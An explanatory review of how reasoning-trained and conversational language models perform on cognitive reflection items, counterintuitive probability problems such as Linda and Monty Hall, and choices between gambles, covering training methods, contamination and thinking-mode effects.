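# Reasoning-trained language models on cognitive reflection tests, probability puzzles and risky choices

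## The tests, the models and two standards of success

Psychologists and economists use short problems to study how people reason and decide. Some of the problems have a tempting wrong answer, some have answers that contradict common intuitions about probability, and some offer a choice between gambles. Researchers now give the same problems to large language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Many recent systems are reasoning models, which write a long chain of working before they answer, usually because one stage of their training rewarded them for solving problems whose answers a program can check. Conversational models follow instructions and answer directly, without that training.

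In the best-known of the tempting questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The task is to work out the price of the ball. The lure, which is the wrong answer that comes to mind first, is ten cents. The correct answer is five cents, because if the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced a test of three such questions as a simple measure of how well people resist the first response that occurs to them.

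The Monty Hall problem is the standard example of a counterintuitive probability puzzle. A contestant faces three closed doors, with a car behind one and a goat behind each of the others. She picks a door. The host knows where the car is and always opens another door with a goat behind it. After opening it, he offers her the chance to switch to the remaining closed door. The question is whether she should switch.

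A question about gambles might offer a choice between $60 for certain and a 70% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise. The gamble's expected value, the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is 0.7 × $100 + 0.3 × $0 = $70. That is more than $60, but it would be a mistake to mark down someone who takes the $60.

Frederick found that people's scores on his three-item cognitive reflection test predict the kinds of choices they make in tests of decision theories, sometimes so closely that the preferences themselves seem to be expressions of cognitive ability. Language models produce their answers very differently from people, so the link may not hold for them.

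### Training a reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token more probable. The stages of training are easiest to follow in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers published the data, the code and the intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then on a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The developers deliberately included worked reasoning in that second batch, so even the "base" model had already been trained on a good deal of it.

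Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still predicts the next token but learns to imitate good answers to a much smaller set of prompts. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, this set had about 2.3 million examples, most of which included long written-out working from two older reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Ettinger and colleagues then added a round of preference tuning on 200,000 pairs of responses, one from a strong model and one from a weak model, to train Olmo to favour the strong model's response.

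The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. The model attempts a problem and receives a fixed reward if an automatic check finds the answer correct, and none otherwise.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the details for an experimental model called R1-Zero. At each training step the model attempts 32 questions, 16 times each. Because a language model picks its tokens partly at random, the 16 attempts differ. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. There is also a reward for keeping to the required format. Each attempt then receives a score, its "advantage", relative to the other attempts at the same question:

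advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format and 4 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The procedure then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in correct attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable, within limits on how much a single step can change the model. If all 16 attempts were right, or all wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups.

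DeepSeek ran this training for 10,400 steps. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew much longer, although the training did not reward length.

Two things about the procedure bear on everything that follows. The check looks at the final answer, so bad working that happens to end in the right place earns the same reward as good working. And the check needs a right answer to compare with. A choice between $60 and a gamble supplies none, unless the question also tells the model to maximise the average payoff. Whatever this kind of reward does to a model's choices between gambles, it does indirectly. (Developers do mix in other rewards. For about a fifth of the prompts in Olmo's reinforcement learning, all of them general conversation, another language model graded the response.)

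### Which stage does what, and what thinking mode changes

Published recipes suggest that reinforcement learning accounts for only part of what a reasoning model does. It can bring out long working by itself, as it did in R1-Zero, which had no fine-tuning on worked solutions. But DeepSeek alternated between the two methods for the R1 it released. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, then reinforcement learning, then a fresh start from the base model with fine-tuning on some 800,000 examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025) describes a four-stage recipe used only for the two flagship models. The smaller Qwen3 models learned by distillation, which means training on the outputs of a larger model. They also write long working, although they had no reinforcement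 learning stage of their own.

The gain from reinforcement learning also varies a good deal. The largest Qwen3 model went from 70.1 to 85.1 on the same mathematics competition in 170 steps, and the whole stage used only 3,995 problems. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, Ettinger and colleagues report a benchmark average of 70.1 after fine-tuning, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added, and 74.1 with preference tuning between the two. These are single runs, so a difference of a point or two is uncertain. Still, imitating other models had already brought Olmo close to its final average on these benchmarks, though one of those models, DeepSeek-R1, owes much of its own skill to reinforcement learning.

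Conversational models sometimes go through these stages too. The direct-answering Olmo, called Instruct, was also trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on more prompts than the reasoning version (about 172,000 against 105,000). According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Instruct's fine-tuning started from the version that had already learned to imitate worked reasoning, and continued on examples without the reasoning. Instruct therefore counts as a conversational model more because of how it behaves than because of how it was trained.

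In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared how 20 language models choose between gambles and found that reasoning and conversational models fall into separate groups. They saw no systematic effect of reinforcement learning in versions of the open models saved after each training stage, and they suspect that the initial fine-tuning divides the two groups. They may be right, but given Instruct's history, the later training to answer briefly could divide the Olmo pair as much as the earlier training to reason. For most commercial systems, nobody outside the company can properly pose the question because the details of the training are unknown, as Marjanović and colleagues point out about OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5.

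A user or developer can change the thinking mode when running a model, without changing its weights. In Qwen3, a short flag in the prompt switches the working off. Software can also do this by inserting an empty block where the working would go, so that the model goes straight to its answer. A third option is to let the model work up to a chosen length, then cut it off and insert a sentence saying that time is short and it must answer now. The Qwen Team trained its models on examples with and without working, but reports that the ability to answer from half-finished working emerged without specific training.

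The thinking setting can make a large difference to results. *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of models have to work out a way of communicating, reports results for one model, Qwen-3.8-Flash, at three settings. It succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens, and 59.7% with no cap. Fewer teams ran out of time with capped thinking than with thinking off, but the number of wrong actions rose from 97 to 109.

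Comparing one model with thinking on and off therefore isolates the effect of the reasoning it writes before answering. It does not compare a reasoning model with a conversational one, because the model keeps all its reasoning training when thinking is off. The method of turning thinking off can also affect accuracy. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) reports that some image and video models scored between 2.0 and 6.4 points lower when given the thinking-mode prompt with an empty thought than in their ordinary "off" setting.

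### Wrong answers and incoherent choices

A grader can mark an answer to the bat-and-ball question without knowing who gave it or what they said earlier. The correct answer is five cents, not ten. Answers to the Monty Hall problem can be marked the same way once the host's behaviour is specified.

Choices between gambles don't work like this. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer independently noticed that an extra dollar matters less to people the more dollars they have. They proposed that a sensible chooser maximises expected utility, which is the same weighted average as before but uses how much the chooser values each payoff instead of its dollar amount. A risk-neutral person values money in proportion to its amount and so chooses by expected value alone. Most people would rather have a sure $100 than an even chance of $50 or $150, and that preference is reasonable.

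Someone with no other money who values any sum by its square root would value the sure $60 at √60, about 7.75, and the gamble at 0.7 × √100 + 0.3 × √0 = 7. She would take the $60, even though the gamble's expected value is $10 higher. If the sure sum were $40, she would take the gamble, since √40 is only about 6.3. Her switching point is $49, because √49 = 7, while a risk-neutral chooser's is $70. The two choose differently whenever the sure sum is between $49 and $70, but both are coherent, in the sense that each person's choices could all come from one stable ranking of the options.

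Now suppose that a third person takes $60 over the gamble, and on another occasion takes the gamble over $65. Either choice would be reasonable alone, but the two together can't be if she prefers more money to less, because she would then prefer $65 to $60, $60 to the gamble, and the gamble to $65. No way of valuing money produces that circle of preferences. The fault appears only when the two choices are compared, and it's impossible to tell which choice was mistaken. Perhaps neither was, and she has no settled view of what the gamble is worth.

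Psychologists draw a related distinction between coherence and correspondence, or agreement with outside facts. Campitelli and Labollita (2010), in *Correlations of cognitive reflection with judgments and choices*, contrast the two and test correspondence by asking people to predict the ratings of chess players. The distinction does not exactly match the one here, since arithmetic, not an outside fact, determines the price of the ball in the bat-and-ball problem. But a grader can score both tasks one answer at a time.

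How much coherence requires is disputed. Expected utility theory rules out more than circular preferences. Its independence axiom, for example, says that someone who prefers one gamble to another must still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the theory as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality but lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it, so some patterns of caution that the theory forbids may be reasonable.

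Claims that a model is "rational" therefore need careful reading. Ge and colleagues compare their 20 models with an idealised agent, *economicus*, that always picks the option with the higher expected value. A model that matches it closely is close to risk neutral, which is only one of many coherent ways to choose. The square-root chooser would match it less well without making any mistakes.

### Where a high score might come from

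A reasoning model may do well on these problems for at least three reasons. It may have worked the problem out, recognised the question and reproduced the known answer, or, in the case of gambles, followed a stable way of choosing that it would apply to any similar choice. All three can produce the same score on a familiar test but different scores on new material.

In one variant of the bat-and-ball problem, the two still cost $1.10 together, but the bat costs $1.00 instead of $1.00 more than the ball, so the ball costs ten cents. A model that works through the wording will get this right, but one that only recognises the problem will tend to give the original answer of five cents. Changing the names and numbers in the original problem tests the same thing, since a model that works through it should still solve it and one that relies on recognition may not. Algebra in the response doesn't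 show that the model worked the problem out, because a model can reproduce a familiar derivation as easily as a familiar answer.

A model may recognize a test question because of contamination, the presence of the question or a close copy in its training data. To reduce this risk, Ettinger and colleagues removed post-training examples that shared at least half of a benchmark question's eight-token sequences. Such a filter would still miss a famous puzzle that is not in any of the benchmarks the developers checked, or a thorough rewording of a question that is. They also cite earlier research in which contaminated data made spurious rewards as effective as real ones during reinforcement learning. Some of what looked like newly learned reasoning may therefore have been present before that training.

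The prediction to test with gambles is different. A model that has learned to calculate expected values should choose by them when the question includes the probabilities and payoffs, and perhaps only then. A model with a stable way of choosing should also keep the same preferences when the gamble is presented differently. If its switching point for the gamble above is $49, it should remain $49 when the sure sum comes first in the question instead of second, when a list of past outcomes replaces the stated 70%, and when the model is asked to price the gamble.

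## Cognitive reflection items: resisting the first answer

A lure is one particular wrong answer, such as saying that the ball costs ten cents. Researchers count it separately from other wrong answers, such as three cents, because only the lure suggests that the person stopped at the first answer that came to mind.

Frederick's other two questions also have lures. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time. The lure is 100 minutes, which completes the pattern of repeated numbers. In the last question, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. How long does it take to cover half the lake? The answer is 47 days, because the patch grows from half the lake to the whole lake on the last day. The lure is 24 days, half of 48.

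Each type also has a shortcut to the right answer. In any price question of this form, the cheaper item costs (total − difference) / 2. The answer to the machine questions is the time already given, and the answer to the lily-pad questions is the total time minus one day. A person or language model that has learned these three rules can get full marks without reflecting.

### Reflection or mathematics?

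All three questions involve arithmetic, so the test might measure only mathematical ability. Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, an adversarial collaboration between researchers with opposing views. They compared a test of eight reflection items with one of eight mathematics questions that were about as hard but had no dominant lure. If reflection items measured only mathematics, the two tests should predict other facts about a person equally well, but the reflection test predicted them better.

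Meyer and colleagues then asked where the extra predictive power came from. They used a statistical model that estimates separate underlying traits from people's scores, and a dual-response method, which collects two responses to each question. Someone who first gives the lure and then the correct answer must have already known the necessary mathematics, whereas someone who is wrong both times may not have. Both methods suggested that the extra predictive power came from reflection.

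Contamination can still distort the scores, and it is a problem for people as well as language models. Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, gave 473 adults a later reflection test called CRT2, which relies less on arithmetic. (One question asks how much dirt is in a hole that measures 3 feet in each direction. The lure, or tempting wrong answer, is 27 cubic feet. The correct answer is none, because it's a hole.) Depending on the question, 41% to 75% of participants had seen it before. Participants gave the lure in 34.4% of answers to questions that were new to them and 15.7% of answers to questions they had seen. People who have seen such puzzles may also differ in other ways, so exposure probably explains only part of the gap.

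### The same comparison for models

Meyer and colleagues' design carries over to language models. A reasoning model that beats a conversational model on reflection items may simply be better at mathematics. Its training has improved reflection in particular only if it helps more on questions with a lure than on equally hard questions without one:

improvement in reflection = (gain on questions with a lure) − (gain on questions without one)

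Each gain is the reasoning model's accuracy minus the conversational model's. Suppose the conversational model solves 60% of the questions with a lure and 60% of those without one. If the reasoning model solves 90% of both, the improvement in reflection is 30 − 30 = 0 points, and the higher score on reflection items shows only that the model has become better at problems of that difficulty. If it solves 90% of the questions with a lure but only 70% of the others, the improvement is 30 − 10 = 20 points.

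The two sets have to be equally hard for the conversational model, not just for people. They also have to be hard enough that neither model gets nearly everything right, because if both score 99%, there is no room for a difference to appear. Counting how many wrong answers are lures would also help, since a more reflective model should give fewer lures even on questions it still gets wrong.

Nobody seems to have published this comparison for a reasoning model and a conversational model built from the same base. Olmo 3 would suit it well because its intermediate versions are published. But someone would probably have to write new lured questions first, harder than the classic ones.

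### How the lure answers came and went

The best-known study of reflection items in language models predates reasoning models. For *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) prepared 150 new questions, 50 of each classic type, because the original three and their solutions were probably in the training data. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents; the tempting wrong answer is 40. The researchers gave the questions to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and a random selection to each of 455 people.

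The smallest models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor the lure. GPT-1, for example, answered "a lot" when asked how many days a growing colony of bats would need to half-fill a cave. Lures replaced such answers as the models grew, rising from less than 5% of responses from the early models to 21% from a mid-sized version of GPT-3 and between 70% and 90% from the largest versions. People gave the lure 55% of the time.

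ChatGPT did not follow this pattern. It gave the lure in 15% of its answers when it ran on GPT-3.5, and never when it ran on GPT-4. It got 59% of the questions right with GPT-3.5 and 96% with GPT-4, compared with 5% for the last GPT-3 model and 38% for people.

The ChatGPT models also wrote out their working, in 97% and 85% of their responses respectively. To test whether written working improved accuracy, Hagendorff and colleagues first told the last GPT-3 model to use algebra. It then gave the lure in 29% of cases, down from 80%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because it often set up or carried out the algebra badly. They then told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation. GPT-3.5's accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4 still got 88% right and gave the lure in 10% of cases, so only a small part of its success depended on written working.

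Hagendorff and colleagues call this a well-developed intuition, but it could also come from learning a shortcut for each of the three question types. When they put solved examples before each question, the last GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 2% to 92% on the machine questions after two examples, and from 12% to 92% on the doubling questions after seven. On the price questions, it reached 78% after about 30 examples. A model can learn to repeat the time in the question, or to subtract one from it, without becoming better at resisting lures in general.

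*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) also tested the questions with the lures removed. The edits cut "more than" from the price questions, broke up the number pattern in the machine questions, and dropped the doubling from the growth questions. The last GPT-3 model then got 100%, 86% and 98% right, respectively. This rules out weak arithmetic as the main cause of its lure answers. But the edits also made the questions easier (without "more than", a price question is a single subtraction), so the edited questions aren't the equally hard ones needed for the comparison above.

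As another kind of control, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, paired each of the 150 questions with a version in which the obvious answer is correct. They gave both to Jev, a model that chooses from a list of options in one step without writing any reasoning. Jev got 99% of the lured questions right and 96% of the others, so it was not simply avoiding obvious answers. Having four options may have helped, since it is easier to check that 20 cents fits the question than to work out the answer. But Hagendorff and Fabi had also tried multiple choice with GPT-3, which still got only 11.7% right. A bigger worry is that the 150 questions, new in 2022, had been public for years by the time Jev answered them.

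### New, renumbered and altered questions

Researchers usually guard against memorised answers by writing new questions. *LogProber* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) estimates whether a model's training data contained a question. A language model assigns a probability to every token of the question. If the question appeared often in training, the first few words make the rest highly predictable. LogProber adds up the logarithms of the probabilities token by token and measures how soon the running total levels off. Yax and colleagues treat a score below 1 as a sign of contamination.

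In this test on Llama 1 7B, an early open model from Meta, the classic reflection items averaged −0.40, and a reworded set that researchers had recently designed for language models averaged 2.64. So the classic items were almost certainly in the training data, and the reworded ones probably weren't.

The method would miss much of the contamination that might have occurred in a reasoning model's later training. Yax and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the reworded items in several ways. When they trained it on questions and answers together, its accuracy rose and its LogProber score fell to −0.83, correctly indicating contamination. When they trained it only to produce the answers, its accuracy also rose, but the score did not reveal the contamination. Instruction fine-tuning commonly trains a model only on the answers, and reinforcement learning likewise adjusts the probabilities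 of the model's attempts, not of the questions. A reasoning model could therefore have been trained on hundreds of variants of the bat-and-ball problem at those stages and still appear uncontaminated.

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024) modified Hagendorff and colleagues' questions. They told five conversational models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, to think step by step, and accepted an answer only if the method was also right.

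In one original question, the number of people with a virus doubles each day and the whole city is infected after 6 days, so half the city is infected after 5. In a changed version, the number triples each day and the question is when 1/27 of the city is infected. Going from 1/27 to the whole city takes three triplings, so the answer is 6 − 3 = 3 days, and subtracting one no longer works. In another version, the number triples every three days and the whole city is infected after 36 days, so the answer is 36 − 9 = 27 days. In the last version, the number triples every 3X days and the whole city is infected after 6Y days, so the answer is 6Y − 9X days.

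The models' average accuracy was 86.8% on the original questions, 68.5% and 53.1% on the two versions with new numbers, and 20.9% on the version with letters. The questions get harder across these versions, but people's accuracy did not fall significantly. However, only five people were tested, all researchers from the same laboratory.

Ma and colleagues then repeated the experiments with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Changing the numbers did not significantly change its accuracy, which is good evidence that it was using more than the subtract-one rule. This doesn't show that reasoning training was the reason, because o1-preview differed from the other five models in many ways.

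o1-preview did much worse when Ma and colleagues kept the wording close to the original but changed the principle. In one altered question, the same number of people fall ill each day, so there is no doubling. It averaged 10.0% on such questions, and 82.5% of its wrong answers were the answers to the original questions. The conversational models had also done badly, averaging 1.5% on the altered price questions. But o1-preview dates from 2024, and its failures may be a poor guide to how current systems perform.

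The scores of current models on reflection items come from an experiment by Weatherhead and colleagues on whether language models can stand in for people in psychological research. They had each model answer as 150 invented people, whose descriptions included a level of cognitive reflection. The models answered the four CRT2 questions and four from a newly assembled test, on which real people gave the lure 41.1% of the time. The table gives the share of lure answers across all eight questions for the models that ran with thinking both on and off.

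| Model | Lures with thinking on | Lures with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12.7% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Thinking made Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro give lure answers more often, although it is supposed to make people give fewer of them. The role-play probably explains this, because a description of an unreflective person calls for wrong answers and a model that thinks first may play the part better. The results with thinking turned on are therefore weak evidence of how easily the models fall for lures.

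The results without extended thinking are more useful, and they suggest that these models answer correctly by default. Even when told to answer as people who often get such questions wrong, the models rarely gave the lure. In four larger runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered all eight questions correctly for every invented person. It gave lures (in 10.2% of answers) only when instructed that plausible wrong answers were the correct way to play the role.

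The literature still lacks a simple set of scores for current reasoning models, tested without role-play on the same questions in their original, reworded and altered forms. Hagendorff and colleagues and Yax and colleagues tested only conversational models and their predecessors, as did most of Ma and colleagues' experiments.

### Walk or drive?

The classic lures involve arithmetic, which reasoning models are trained on most. In February 2026, a question with no arithmetic spread across social media. Someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance makes walking the lure, but the correct answer is to drive because the car has to be there. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the person who first posted the question tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended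 walking.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured the probabilities that seven open-weight models from the Qwen and GPT-OSS families assigned to "walk" and "drive" as an immediate answer, without any working. Six of the seven assigned a higher probability to "walk" in every wording of the question.

They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Distance should make no difference, since the car has to come along however far away the car wash is. But the preference for walking faded with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance does matter. The need to bring the car only shifted the models towards driving by a roughly constant amount. The six failing models didn't switch to driving until the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving at every distance,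 but its curve had the same shape. It got the answer right because its preference for walking was already weak, even for a coffee shop 10 metres away.

A model might also say "drive" because it recommends driving for every errand. To catch this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices. In each pair, a small edit removes the hidden requirement, such as replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. They scored each model by how often it made the choice the requirement calls for when the requirement was present, minus how often it made that choice when the requirement was absent. A perfect score is 1, and a model that ignores the requirement scores 0.

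DeepSeek R1 acted on 96% of the real requirements and 12% of the absent ones, for a score of 0.84. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real requirement but acted on 18% of the absent ones, so it scored 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61, and Llama 4 Scout, a conversational model, came last with 0.41. The human raters scored 0.87, which is slightly inflated because their ratings also determined which pairs Li and colleagues kept. Most of the missed requirements were of the car-wash kind, in which something has to be at the destination. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on the car, the average model chose driving only 46% of the time.

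These scores don't isolate the effect of thinking, because Li and colleagues left each model on its default setting. When they told four of the models, including DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.4, to think step by step, no score changed by more than 0.013.

The only results for the car wash question with thinking on and off seem to be in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by the blogger chorrocks, who ran each setting once in May 2026 through the ordinary chat products. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all answered "walk" with thinking off, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus and Moonshot's Kimi failed either way. This is weak evidence that thinking helps. The four wrong GPT answers were identical word for word, so they may amount to a single observation. GPT-5.2 with thinking off also gave the right answer through Microsoft's Copilot, where the prompt included an instruction to use only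 its own reasoning.

The prompt surrounding a question can affect whether a model answers it correctly. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a question whose correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The model recommended driving in all 100 trials when the prompt contained only the question and a reasoning template. When the same template was inside a long prompt of the kind that commercial products use, it recommended driving in none of 20 trials. With a second long prompt, it recommended driving in 6 of 20. Seven of those 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only 2 of the 7 recommended driving.

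In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found this gap between noticing a problem and acting on it on a larger scale. They wrote 1,145 questions that invite a calculation about an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap on 54.8% of the questions, while DeepSeek-R1 avoided it on 23.8%. GLM-5.1 avoided it on only 27.1%, and on 44.0% it identified the problem but went along with the plan anyway. Wu and colleagues selected questions that a strong reasoning model had failed, so these rates don't measure how common such failures are in everyday use.

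### Overriding a first answer, or starting with the right one

The traditional explanation for a correct answer to a reflection item is that the person thought of the lure, then checked and rejected it. Hagendorff and Fabi point out that some recent research also allows for people whose first intuition is correct. Either could be true of a reasoning model, and its written working might seem to show which. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares models with and without reasoning training across seven families, and reports self-correction in roughly 21–55% of the reasoning models' responses and 3–15% of the others'.

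But a model can correct a step without changing its answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tracked the answers in 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1, on five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model marked each point where the working reached a possible final answer. Kang and colleagues counted everything after the first such point as reflection, and checked whether each new answer differed from the one before.

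Over 90% of the reflections repeated the previous answer. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, when they should do the opposite if the purpose is to catch mistakes.

Training on long solutions that include checking seems to help so much mainly because it improves a model's first answer. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two conversational models on correct solutions cut off after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on solutions with six answers scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that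 longer solutions expose a model to more ways of approaching the same problem.

The resemblance between a reasoning model's second thoughts and a person's is largely superficial, at least in mathematics. But the models may still deliberate in a useful sense. Unlike the ten cents that springs to mind in the bat-and-ball problem, a model's first answer in this study often comes after a long stretch of working, which may do what deliberation does for people. Ordinary mathematics problems also lack a strongly tempting wrong answer, so the models may have had few such answers to correct.

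The answer a model gives without any working is a closer counterpart to a person's quick answer. Running the same model with thinking off and then on would roughly match the dual-response method. On the classic items and their variants, the quick answer is usually correct already, so deliberation has few wrong answers to override. GPT-4 got 88% right without explanation, Jev got 99% right when choosing from a list of options, and the models in the table above rarely gave the lure with thinking off.

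On the car wash question, six of Li and colleagues' seven models leaned towards the lure when they had to answer immediately. If thinking does lead the GPT models to the right answer on this question, as the single runs suggest, it may do so by overriding their first answer. Thinking can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In an April run that chorrocks describes, DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its working, but then began to treat the question as a riddle and recommended walking. In May it again treated the question as a riddle but kept the right answer.

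Kang and colleagues' method could settle whether reasoning models resist lures on reflection items, although nobody seems to have used it that way. Researchers would give the models new questions with lures, mark each possible answer in their working, and count how often a model reaches the lure first and then abandons it. If that happens often, the models are doing something like what Meyer and colleagues measured in people. If the lure hardly ever appears, a high score reflects good first answers rather than resistance to bad ones.

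## Counterintuitive probability problems

Like cognitive reflection items, many probability problems have a tempting wrong answer and a right one that can be proved. The right answer can be hard to believe even after seeing the proof. Many of these problems need only elementary arithmetic, so a wrong answer often points to a mistake in the setup rather than in the calculation.

### Two common errors

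In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described to people a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

People tend to choose the second option, but it can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller and, if she is, a 90% chance that she is also an active feminist. The probability of both is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, which is less than 0.05. Judging the combination more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. (Some people may take the first option to mean that Linda is a bank teller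 and not a feminist, in which case choosing the second is reasonable.)

Base-rate neglect is the error of ignoring how common something is when judging new evidence about it. *Counterintuitive Problems in Discrete Probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) gives an example with a basket of 54 red apples and 6 green ones. A blindfolded man can tell an apple's colour by touch with 85% accuracy, whether it is red or green. He takes an apple at random and says it is green. How likely is it to be green?

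The correct answer is 17/44, or about 39%, though 85% is tempting. If he handled all 60 apples, he would on average call 5.1 of the 6 green apples green (0.85 × 6), along with 8.1 of the 54 red ones (0.15 × 54). Only 5.1 of the 13.2 apples he called green would be green.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. It multiplies the initial probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, then divides each product by the sum of the products. The product is 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 for a green apple and 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 for a red one, so the probability that the apple is green is 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.135) = 17/44.

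### From Linda to Bob

The Linda problem is so famous that a model can easily have learned the answer without learning the rule. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in nine conversational models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. They say a model has "token bias" if changing words that don't affect a problem's logic shifts the model's answers in a predictable direction.

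In one experiment, the models answered 500 new conjunction problems, each preceded by a solved example. The example was the original Linda problem in one version and the same problem about someone called Bob in the other. Every model did worse when the example was about Bob.

To check whether such differences were due to chance, Jiang and colleagues counted the problems that a model solved in only one of the two versions. If its mistakes were random, each version should account for about half of these problems. Suppose a model solved 60 problems only in the Linda version and 30 only in the Bob version. The test statistic is (60 − 30) / √(60 + 30), or about 3.2, and chance alone rarely produces a value above 2.

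Another experiment varied the detail that makes the wrong option attractive. One problem described Kai, a community leader who is passionate about preserving his cultural heritage. The models had to say whether he was more likely to work in law enforcement, or to work in law enforcement and take part in cultural preservation organisations. In nearly every comparison, they did better when the added detail was unrelated to the description, such as learning to play the ukulele. Like people, they tended to be misled by details that fit the description.

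The test used by Jiang and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that the models rely mainly on token bias. A model that applied the conjunction rule correctly to 80% of the problems after the Linda example and 70% after the Bob example would also show a significant difference, even though it was usually right both times. The models they tested are also old, and newer ones no longer seem to make the usual errors on the classic questions.

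Familiar wording can still strongly affect a model that answers without any working. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, which had done very well on reflection items by choosing answers from a list. Jev answered the original conjunction question correctly in all 500 trials but an edited version wrongly in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95% in its wrong answers.

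The researchers then wrote 30 more conjunction problems and ran each 500 times. Jev chose the wrong option 54% of the time. It was always right on eleven problems and always wrong on nine, and on two others its accuracy was either 0% or 100%, depending on which option came first. These results show that Jev doesn't apply the conjunction rule reliably. It is unknown whether a reasoning model would do so on the same 30 problems.

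### Twenty counterintuitive problems

The apple problem comes from *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), which tested models from eight companies. The three mathematicians, from the University of Florence, wrote or adapted 20 problems that invite a wrong intuition. Some disguise classic paradoxes, some come from puzzles that the mathematician Daniel Litt posted online, and others are original. For comparison, the study also used 50 standard exercises from an Italian university textbook.

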